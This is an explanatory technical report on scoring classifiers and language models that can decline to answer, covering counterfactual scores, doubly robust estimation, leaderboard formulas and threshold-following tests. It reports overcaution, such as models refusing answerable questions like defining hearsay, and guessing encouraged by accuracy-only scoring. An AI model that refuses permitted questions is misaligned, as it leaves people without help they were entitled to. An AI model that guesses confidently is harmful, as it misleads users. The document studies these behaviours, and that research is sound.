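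Each range is as wide as the share of inputs the classifier declined, which is 40 percentage points for A and 20 for B. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) derives the same rule for missing data in general and traces the approach to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989. The approach needs no assumptions about why data are missing, but the bounds are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered such bounds for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them for this reason.

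B's range lies entirely inside A's, so the bounds do not rank the two classifiers. They do show what the ranking depends on. If A is right on a share a of its withheld predictions and B on a share b, A has the higher counterfactual score when

570 + 400a > 720 + 200b, or a > 0.375 + b/2.

If half of B's withheld predictions are right, for example, more than 62.5% of A's must be right for A to come out ahead.

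An evaluator can narrow the ranges by assuming a limit on how much accuracy differs between the withheld predictions and the answers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a bounded-variation assumption. If each classifier's withheld predictions are between 10 and 40 percentage points less accurate than its answers, A's score lies between 79% and 91%, and B's between 82% and 88%. The ranges still overlap, and the evaluator has to justify the 10- and 40-point limits with knowledge from outside the test.

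Researchers also use worst-case ranges to check whether a conclusion holds whatever the missing answers would have been. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how much an ideology stated in a biography changed language models' responses, some of which were missing. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the worst-case range for the effect ran from −0.045 to 1.146, so its direction was uncertain. Counting the missing responses as neutral gave an effect of 0.551. The effect would be zero or negative only if the missing responses were close to the least favourable ones possible.

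### How accurate are withheld answers?

With some systems, a researcher can simply make the classifier answer. Three experiments with language models gave very different results:

- *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) made the model Qwen3-8B answer questions it had declined. It got 10.94% of them right, compared with 53.84% of the questions it had chosen to answer.
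- *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen the option "Unknown" and removed that option. The models then got about 66% right, where guessing would have given 50%.
- *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained versions of a model with different penalties for wrong answers. The version with no penalty solved 88.5% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 33.6% of those that a mildly penalised version declined, and 75.2% of those that a heavily penalised one declined.

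The figures in the last experiment come from a different version of the model than the ones that abstained, so they only approximate what those versions would have scored. Even so, accuracy on declined questions varies too much between systems for an evaluator to assume a standard value. It also depends on how often a system abstains. The heavily penalised version declined about a third of all the problems, and therefore declined many easy ones.

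### The doubly robust estimator, term by term

If both conditions hold, the evaluator can estimate the counterfactual score from the visible answers. Choe and colleagues use a method from medical statistics called doubly robust estimation. It averages the following quantity over all test inputs:

m + (a / q) × (s − m).

Each symbol refers to a single input:

- **m** is the predicted score. The evaluator trains a model on the answered inputs to predict how well the classifier scores on inputs like this one, and applies it to every input.
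- **a** is 1 if the classifier answered and 0 if it abstained. It removes the correction for declined inputs, where the true score is unknown.
- **s** is the classifier's actual score on this input, so s − m is the amount by which the evaluator's model was wrong.
- **q** is the estimated chance that the classifier answers an input like this one. It comes from another model, which the evaluator trains on all the answers and abstentions.

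Dividing by q makes each answered input stand in for similar ones that the classifier declined. In the worked case, the classifier answers 30% of hard inputs, so each answered one counts as 3.3 hard inputs.

Suppose the evaluator's score model, m, ignores difficulty and predicts 86.25% for every input. Its average is 8.75 points too high. On the 450 answered easy inputs, m predicts 388.1 right answers and the classifier gets 427.5, or 39.4 more. Dividing this difference by 0.9 gives a correction of +43.75. On the 150 answered hard inputs, the classifier gets 39.4 fewer right than predicted, and dividing by 0.3 gives −131.25. The total correction is −87.5 on 1,000 inputs, or −8.75 points, which brings the estimate to exactly 77.5%.

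The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either model is right:

| Predicted score m | Chance of an answer q | Average of m | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (95% and 60%) | Right (90% and 30%) | 77.5% | 0 | 77.5% |
| Right | Wrong (60% for all) | 77.5% | 0 | 77.5% |
| Wrong (86.25% for all) | Right | 86.25% | −8.75 points | 77.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86.25% | 0 | 86.25% |

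In practice, both models are slightly wrong. The bias is the average over inputs of the product of their errors divided by q, so it is much smaller than either error when both are small. If each model is off by about 0.1 and q is 0.5, the bias is at most about 0.02.

The evaluator should not test these models on the inputs they were trained on. To avoid this, Choe and colleagues use cross-fitting. They split the test set into parts and calculate m and q for each part with models trained on the other parts. The spread of the quantity across inputs gives a standard error and a confidence interval for its average. To compare two classifiers, the evaluator calculates the quantity for both on each input and subtracts. This works even for inputs that one or both classifiers declined.

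The usual interval assumes a test set of fixed size and independent inputs. Choe and colleagues give a somewhat wider interval that allows a customer to check the result repeatedly as more images arrive. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) extends the theory to data that come in groups, such as several ratings from the same user. Photographs of a patient's left and right eyes are a similar case.

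### A simulation with known answers

Choe and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true scores. Each test set had 2,000 points in a square. A diagonal line separated the two classes, and 15% of the labels were flipped at random. One classifier used the correct straight boundary and the other a curved one. Each abstained 80% of the time near its own boundary and 20% of the time elsewhere.

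| Classifier | Counterfactual score | Selective score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Curved boundary | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Abstaining does not help the straight-boundary classifier, because its only errors come from flipped labels, which are equally common everywhere. The curved-boundary classifier makes many of its errors near its boundary, where it usually abstains, so its selective score leaves out many of them. The classifiers differ by about 0.12 in counterfactual score but by less than half that in selective score.

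Choe and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times with three ways of estimating the gap. The plug-in method averages m without the correction. Inverse probability weighting averages (a / q) × s, so it uses no score model. A sound 95% interval should miss the true gap in about 5% of runs. Each cell gives the share of intervals that missed it, followed by their average width:

| Models for m and q | Plug-in | Inverse probability weighting | Doubly robust |
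|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100%, 0.00 | 76%, 0.09 | 100%, 0.04 |
| Random forest | 64%, 0.02 | 14%, 0.13 | 5%, 0.07 |
| Super learner | 91%, 0.01 | 3%, 0.12 | 5%, 0.06 |

The super learner combines several kinds of model, including a random forest. With either the super learner or a random forest alone, the doubly robust intervals missed the true value about as often as they should and were about half as wide as those from weighting. With linear models, the intervals always missed it. The classifiers abstain in a band across the middle of the square, which a linear model cannot represent, so both m and q were wrong, and double robustness does not protect against that.

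The method also needs every input to have a high enough chance of an answer. When Choe and colleagues reduced ε, the minimum chance, below 0.2, the intervals missed the true value too often even with flexible models. An input with a 20% chance of an answer counts five times when the classifier answers it, and one with a 1% chance would count 100 times, so a few answers to such unlikely inputs could dominate the estimate. The main simulation used an ε of 0.2, the lowest value at which the method worked. The researchers also used this minimum to limit their estimates of q, which an evaluator could do only if the vendor disclosed the minimum.

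### Three comparisons on real images

The other experiments used 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 and a Brier score on which higher is better. All the classifiers shared the same pre-trained network up to its last layers. Choe and colleagues could see the withheld predictions, so they could check each interval against the actual difference in scores on all 5,000 images:

| What differed between the classifiers | Actual difference | 95% interval |
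|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Two random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Output layers | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

In the comparison of thresholds, the stricter classifier had a selective score 0.06 higher and coverage 20 points lower. Both classifiers had the same base classifier, so their counterfactual scores were equal, and the method correctly detected no difference. In the comparison of output layers, the method correctly showed that the classifier with several layers was worse, although the true difference was barely inside the interval.

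The fixed thresholds break the positivity condition, so the method had no guarantee in that comparison. Choe and colleagues explain that it worked anyway because the two classifiers declined similar images and had similar average scores on the images they declined, 0.604 and 0.576. Someone testing a black box would know neither fact, so they couldn't tell whether the interval was misleading. One interval per comparison also can't show whether the method would be right 95% of the time on real images. The evidence for the 95% rate comes from the simulation.

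### Most thresholds are fixed

The biggest practical objection to the counterfactual score is that it can't be estimated without further assumptions if a classifier either always answers a given input or never does. A plain confidence threshold works this way, and so does the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues, except for inputs exactly at its threshold.

Choe and colleagues respond that regulators could require vendors to give auditors a version of the classifier that reveals at least a share ε of the predictions it would otherwise withhold. They also cite research in which random abstention improved results, either on inputs unlike the training data or under a fairness requirement. They mention a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which in 16 incidents handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash. A safety record that covers only the time the software is driving would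 omit such failures.

If A revealed a random fifth of its 400 withheld predictions, the auditor would see about 80. If 70% of these were right, the estimated counterfactual score would be 57% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Without these predictions, the bounds on the score are 40 points apart. Showing the same predictions to patients would add about 24 wrong answers, so an audit should use old photographs whose diagnosis is already known.

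Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, call the assumption of random abstention impractical for systems that pass declined inputs to a person. They study how much accuracy changes when the person decides instead of the program. If the program's withheld predictions are available, this change is the person's accuracy on the declined inputs minus the program's. On a dataset of hate speech, people were 1.9 points more accurate than the program over all inputs, but 29.5 points more accurate on the tenth of inputs the program was least suited to answer. Passing that tenth to people therefore raised overall accuracy by about 3 points.

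The effect can vary between groups. When a program answered 80% of chest X-rays and passed the rest to an expert, accuracy on the X-rays it passed on rose by 26.2 points for men. For women the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the effect differs by sex, since the researchers did not report a direct test of the difference. On a dataset of galaxy images, people were less accurate than the program on the inputs it declined when coverage was below 70%.

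If the withheld predictions are not available, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares the classifier's accuracy on inputs it only just answered with a person's accuracy on inputs it only just declined. Inputs on either side of a fixed threshold should be almost equally difficult, so the difference in accuracy shows the effect of deferring to the person at that threshold. The classifier does not have to abstain at random, but the evaluator must know how its confidence score orders the inputs. On the four real datasets, many of the estimated effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because few inputs lie near the threshold.

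The same idea can help with a classifier that has a fixed threshold and no human partner. If 75% of the answers just above the threshold are right, about 75% of the predictions just below it probably are too. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, that would be a reason to raise the threshold. But this estimate doesn't cover inputs far below the threshold, so it can't give a counterfactual score for the whole test set.

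### Should a classifier get credit for abstaining well?

Abstention does not affect the counterfactual score. Suppose two programs share a base classifier that is right on 850 of 1,000 inputs, and each declines 150. One declines the 150 inputs it would have got wrong, and the other declines 150 it would have got right. Both have a counterfactual score of 85%, although the first gives no wrong answers and the second gives 150.

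Classification quality, which counts correct answers and declined inputs that the base classifier would have got wrong, does give these two programs different scores, 100% and 70%. But it can give a worse base classifier a higher score. Choe and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, here called U and V, that each receive 100 inputs. Both answer the 50 easy inputs correctly and decline 40 of the 50 hard ones. On hard inputs, U's base classifier is 80% accurate and V's is 60%.

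| | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Answered right | 58 | 56 |
| Answered wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Withheld though right | 32 | 24 |
| Withheld though wrong | 8 | 16 |
| Selective accuracy | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Counterfactual score | 90% | 80% |
| Classification quality | 66% | 72% |

V has the higher classification quality because it had more errors to withhold. But U abstains just as often and gives fewer wrong answers, so U has the lower total loss for every abstention penalty below 1. In this case the counterfactual score gives the same ranking as the total loss, and classification quality does not.

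The two measures are closely linked. Adding them counts each answered right prediction twice and each withheld prediction once, so

counterfactual score + classification quality = 2 × (right answers / inputs) + share declined.

Any evaluator with the correct labels can compute the right-hand side of the formula, so an estimate of either measure gives an estimate of the other. For A, the right-hand side is 1.54, so a counterfactual score of 85% would mean a classification quality of 69%. Condessa and colleagues had a version of this formula but assumed that the evaluator could see the withheld predictions.

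The counterfactual score suits a customer who will later use the version that always answers, or a hospital that may have to rely on withheld predictions when no doctor is available. Classification quality suits an engineer comparing abstention rules for one base classifier when the penalty for abstaining is one half.

Neither measure is needed if a doctor reads every declined photograph and nobody will use the withheld predictions. If the doctor is right on 95% of the photographs A declines, the clinic is right on 57% + 0.4 × 95% = 95% of patients, whatever A would have predicted for them. Franc and colleagues note that predictions on declined inputs do not affect selective risk or coverage. A network trained to specialise in the inputs it answers may therefore have a low counterfactual score and still be the better choice for that clinic.

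## How are language models compared when they may decline to answer?

A language model replies in free text, so it declines a question by writing that it does not know or needs more information. An evaluator must first decide which replies count as answers, and can then count right, wrong and withheld answers as for any classifier that can abstain.

### Grading the replies

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, grades replies in a typical way. The original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second language model grades each reply. One question is about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks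 "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model writes that it can't be certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

It can be hard to tell a hedged answer from a refusal. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open language models with a prompt that allowed them to abstain. In 12.7% of replies, the first sentence declared an abstention. A grading model counted another 7.7% of replies as abstentions, although their first sentence did not declare one. A rule that looks for abstention phrases in the first sentence would count these as answers. For one model, the two methods gave abstention rates of 20% and 1%.

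Graders can also mark correct answers wrong. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a listed one. When they reviewed 150 replies, they found 40 correct answers that this method had marked wrong. They had deliberately sampled different kinds of reply, so the share of grading errors among all replies may be quite different.

### One prompt usually gives one operating point

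Customers of a commercial language model usually can't adjust a threshold for declining, because the model answers or declines directly in the text it generates. Each combination of model and prompt therefore gives one operating point.

Changing the prompt changes a model's operating point, but the evaluator can't choose what the new one will be. Lei and colleagues gave four models the questions in UtilityBench, half of which have no proper answer. Without extra instructions, all four models answered more than 70% of the questions. With a hint to answer only if they had sufficient information and confidence, they answered between 49% and 55%.

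An evaluator can still draw a curve if the model outputs a confidence score with each answer, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. This works poorly if almost every answer gets the same score. In Moon's tests, most scores were close to the maximum, which left few useful thresholds.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests measure only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this scoring encourages developers to build models that guess, and finds that the vast majority of popular tests use it.

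One example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declines many questions and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy over all questions.

The first of the argument's two parts concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in that text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false answers is roughly at least the share of such facts. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

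The second part concerns later training, which could teach the model to decline these questions. Developers choose data and methods partly by test scores, so a method that replaces guesses with refusals may appear to make the model worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real questions have no available answer, so better knowledge would not remove the problem.

Kalai and colleagues propose using what they call an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in each question. For example, the prompt could tell the model that an abstention earns 75% credit. This has the same effect as the exam scheme with a required confidence of 75%, which deducts 3 marks for a wrong answer and corresponds to an abstention penalty of 0.25.

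One experiment tested how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without a stated rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so ranking by accuracy favoured leaving it out. With stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, every model scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty.

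The result at zero penalty comes from a modified safeguard, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. A developer who kept the abstaining version would still lose accuracy. The experiment shows which scores would encourage developers to use a safeguard, but it doesn't show that different scoring has led anyone to build more reliable models.

### Leaderboard formulas and their winners

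Artificial Analysis publishes three numbers for each model in AA-Omniscience. They are defined as follows, for a model that gets r answers right and w wrong on n questions. The leaders come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test launched in October 2026.

| Measure | Formula | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | r / n | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |
| Hallucination rate | w / (n − r) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
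| Net score | 100 × (r − w) / n | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

Each formula has a different winner. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of questions wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies an accuracy of about 59%:

accuracy − 0.11 × (1 − accuracy) = 0.54.

On 100 questions, Carbon gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while Fable gives about 68 right and 22 wrong. The remaining replies are refusals or partly right answers, which count as zero in the net score.

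If each wrong answer loses L points, these counts give totals of about 58.6 − 4.6L for Carbon and 68 − 22L for Fable. The two tie when L is about 0.54, which corresponds to an abstention penalty of about 0.65, and Carbon leads when L is higher. Fable therefore ranks first on accuracy, where L is 0, and Carbon ranks first on the net score, where L is 1. Someone who thinks a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good should prefer Carbon on these figures.

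The hallucination rate can't rank models by itself, because a model that never answers has a perfect 0%. Such a model also has a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the first results that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, because only three models scored above zero.

Artificial Analysis also combines the results in its broader Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Carbon gets about 10.3 of these 15 points and Fable about 8.4.

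This combination can penalize a right answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 5. It earns 7.0 points for accuracy and 0.83 for its hallucination rate of 25/30, or 7.83 in total. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, it earns 7.1 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 25/29 because the same 25 errors are divided by one fewer question. The total falls to 7.79. The drop is small, but no abstention penalty between 0 and 1 could justify it, since the model has gained a right answer without making any new errors.

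### UtilityBench and errors of unequal harm

All these formulas penalize a wrong film date as much as a wrong drug dose, whereas UtilityBench has a separate penalty for each error. To build it, Lei and colleagues took 7,500 answerable questions from 17 existing tests. They took another 7,500, which a model should refuse to answer, from a collection called AbstentionBench. These include questions with false premises or missing information.

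A right answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point. A needless refusal loses 2 points, because someone else then has to deal with the question. A wrong answer loses between 0.07 and 104.7 points, depending on the question, with a median penalty of 2 and a mean of 5.1.

The benchmark's main score, UtilityAUC, is the area under a curve, rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. To plot the curve, the evaluator keeps the model's most trusted replies, replaces the rest with refusals, and calculates the average utility, repeating this for every number of replies kept.

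Lei and colleagues prove that this area can detect differences in harm that AURC misses. Suppose two systems give the same ten answers, with errors at ranks 2 and 9 in the confidence order. One error is a film date with a cost of 1, and the other is a drug dose with a cost of 20. The first system trusts the wrong date more, and the second trusts the wrong dose more. AURC uses only the positions of the errors, so it is the same for both. The area under the utility curve differs by

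(9 − 2) / 10² × (20 − 1) = 1.33

before rescaling, in favour of the system that is less confident about the dose. The same argument applies to every measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC with ordinary errors.

An evaluator could weight errors by their cost in AURC, but that would still ignore the value of right answers. In another example from the paper, one answer has a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1, while a second has a 90% chance and an error cost of 1. Their expected losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so a cost-weighted AURC would rank the first answer higher. Counting the benefit of a right answer reverses the order, since the expected utilities are 0.01 and 0.80.

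### Why Gemini 3.6 Flash scored above GPT-5.6 Sol

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75.0% of the answerable questions right, compared with 61.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its UtilityAUC was 0.730 against Gemini's 0.823. The published percentages imply these approximate counts:

| Questions and replies | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 5,623 | 4,629 |
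| Answerable, wrong | 1,676 | 1,168 |
| Answerable, refused | 201 | 1,703 |
| No proper answer, refused | 4,683 | 6,891 |
| No proper answer, answered anyway | 2,817 | 609 |

Sol answers much more often than Gemini. For example, when asked for the best treatment for a woman with trembling hands, with no diagnosis given, Sol chose a drug and Gemini declined to answer. But Gemini also declined to define hearsay evidence, which Sol explained correctly.

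Six of the seven language models that judged the error costs were also among the 20 tested, but Sol and Gemini were not judges. Lei and colleagues also collected judgements from 25 master's and doctoral students on a sample of 1,500 questions. The rank correlation between the students' costs and the models' was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports the order of the costs but not their size, because the researchers set the median at 2 themselves, citing evidence that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

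Gemini's lead in average utility does not depend much on these judgements. If every error had the same cost, Gemini would have the higher average whenever that cost was above about 0.66. The lead depends more on the share of questions that have no proper answer, which is half in this test. On the answerable half alone, Sol would have the higher average for any shared error cost below about 7.9. A company whose customers rarely ask unanswerable questions might reasonably prefer Sol.

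The ranking also depends on the penalty for needless refusals. Lei and colleagues varied this penalty from 0 to 64 and found that the ranking of all 20 models changed little between 0.5 and 4. It changed more at 8 and substantially from 16, with Sol rising as the penalty grew. If every error carried the mean penalty of 5.1, Sol and Gemini would have the same average utility at a refusal penalty of about 10.

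This penalty also affects which questions a model should answer. For an answerable question with error cost L and refusal penalty C, the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L).

With C at 2, answering is better than refusing when the probability of a correct answer is above 86% for an error cost of 20, or above 50% for an error cost of 5. When the error cost is 2 or less, answering is always at least as good as refusing. Half of the questions have error costs this low, so on those the model mainly has to detect whether a proper answer exists.

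Another limitation is that the main comparison set confidence to 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. All of a model's answers then tie, so the result does not show whether the model assigns higher confidence to its harmless answers than to its dangerous ones. In a test with five other models on 3,000 questions, using a confidence number written by the model raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.043 when the prompt included the hint about refusing. Gains of that size would not close the 0.093 gap between Sol and Gemini, but they could reorder many models in the middle of the table.

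The prompt had larger effects. Lei and colleagues compared the hint with no extra instruction and with an instruction to consider the consequences of an error:

| Model | No extra instruction | Hint about refusing | Consider consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

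DeepSeek ranks last with no extra instruction and first when told to consider consequences. The main ranking used each model with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Turning reasoning on or up in four models raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points, but the models also answered more questions they should have refused, and their UtilityAUC changed by between −0.057 and +0.033.

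A program that refused every question would average −0.5 points per question at the main setting. The best possible area before rescaling is 0.625. If answerable and unanswerable questions carry similar penalties, the published median and mean imply that the worst possible area is at most about −3.8. The program's UtilityAUC would then be at least 0.74, higher than Sol's 0.730, so Sol's answers may have done more harm than good at these penalties.

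### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues' proposal assumes that a model can act on the stated rule. In their experiment, the four commercial models abstained more when the required confidence was higher. But when it was 75% or 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

Moon tested this more closely on open models. The main study used 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from four model families. The study used 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA, both sets of short factual questions.

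On half of these questions, Moon compared two forms of the prompt. One stated only the scoring rule. The other also told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained at three required levels of confidence:

| Model | Rule only: 50%, 75%, 90% | With "I abstain" line: 50%, 75%, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80%, 70%, 68% | 97%, 97%, 98% |
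| Tulu 3 8B | 8%, 4%, 3% | 82%, 76%, 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5%, 6%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12%, 10%, 8% | 92%, 93%, 94% |
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24%, 20%, 19% | 93%, 91%, 92% |

At a required confidence of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising the requirement from 50% to 90% lowered abstention, by only 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it, even though a stricter requirement should never make a model answer more often.

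With the line, abstention was already so high at the 50% threshold that it had little room to rise. A model could also follow the rule and show no change if it thought nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. But abstention did not rise without the line either, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that had more room, abstaining on 38% to 66% of questions.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher threshold. When the prompt contained only the rule, the checkpoints' decisions across five thresholds violated this requirement on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40.1% for one checkpoint.

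The models may have understood the rule but not known how likely they were to be right. To check, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Some of them also relied on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

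These results may not apply to larger models. Moon tested models with at most 32 billion parameters. With the 75% rule, one of the two largest, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above the score for refusing everything, while all 12 main checkpoints scored below it.

An engineer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each checkpoint judge whether its own answer was correct, and used labelled questions to convert the judgement into a probability. A separate program then released only answers whose probability was above the threshold. Average coverage fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But this method depends on suitable labelled questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, the system scored lower than it would have by refusing every question.

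### Training a model to follow the threshold

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues reported trying to teach Qwen3-14B to abstain at whatever threshold the prompt specified. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each training run used 504 questions with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. They then tested the model at 65% and 85%, which were not used in training.

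They compared four versions of the training, with three runs of each. In one version, the penalty for a wrong answer depended on the requested threshold. A control version saw the same prompts but always used the penalty for 75%. The researchers also tested two methods that leave the model unchanged and decide which answers to release, the calibrated filter and the learned selector from the earlier comparisons. The table averages the results over the two test thresholds, except for selective risk, which combines all the answers:

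| Method | Score, TriviaQA | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Trained, penalty follows threshold | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Trained, fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
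| Refusing everything | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

Training made the model more cautious but did not clearly teach it to follow the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered TriviaQA coverage by 2.0 points in the version with a changing penalty and by 2.2 points in the control. The two versions' scores differed by 0.036 (99% interval −0.022 to 0.084), and the control did better in one of the three runs.

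One possible reason is that this training compares each reply with the average of the others in its group. If all eight replies in a group are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparisons do not change. The model can learn about the penalty only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

The selector scored 0.018 higher than the filter on TriviaQA, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than refusing every question would have. Three runs of one model are too few to show that such training can't work.

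Moon instead trained OLMo 3 7B on examples that showed whether to answer at each threshold. With examples at only two thresholds, the model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, which was not in its training examples, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. With examples at four thresholds, coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. However, an unrelated instruction could undo the learned abstention. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words brought coverage back up to 93%.

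### What this does to a ranking

If models ignore the stated threshold, a ranking at that threshold mostly compares how cautious they are by habit. Suppose a model J is 95% accurate on 500 questions, 60% on another 300 and 20% on the last 200. It always answers the first two groups, whatever the prompt requires. A rival, Q, is 92%, 45% and 10% accurate on the same groups, and always answers only the first. J knows more in every group. These are their totals when a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty for a wrong one matches the threshold:

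| Required confidence | Points lost per wrong answer | J, ignoring the threshold | J, following it | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 510 | 510 | 420 |
| 75% | 3 | 220 | 400 | 340 |
| 90% | 9 | −650 | 250 | 100 |

Q's fixed pattern of answering and declining happens to suit all three thresholds. J would beat Q at every threshold if it followed the rule, but it doesn't, so it loses at 75% and 90%. Q is still the better choice at those two thresholds for a customer who will control the model only through this prompt. A customer who can filter J's answers by a good confidence score should choose J.

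If a model ignores the threshold, its counts of right and wrong answers stay about the same at every threshold, so an evaluator could calculate all its scores from one test. Models that adjust their answers to the threshold need a separate test at each one. The tie between Carbon and Fable at a penalty of 0.54, for example, assumes that both would give the same answers if the prompt stated that penalty.

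The ranking may also depend on prompt wording unrelated to the threshold. Moon's "I abstain" line made most checkpoints decline almost everything, so they scored about the same as if they had refused every question. At a threshold of 90%, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so when a checkpoint answers about 40 of 500 questions, a few grading decisions can change the ranking. Changing the grades of two or three replies per checkpoint would have erased the differences between this prompt and the outside threshold at 75% and 90%.

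Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. An evaluator can check the second by running the same questions at two thresholds and counting those the model declines at the lower threshold but answers at the higher one.
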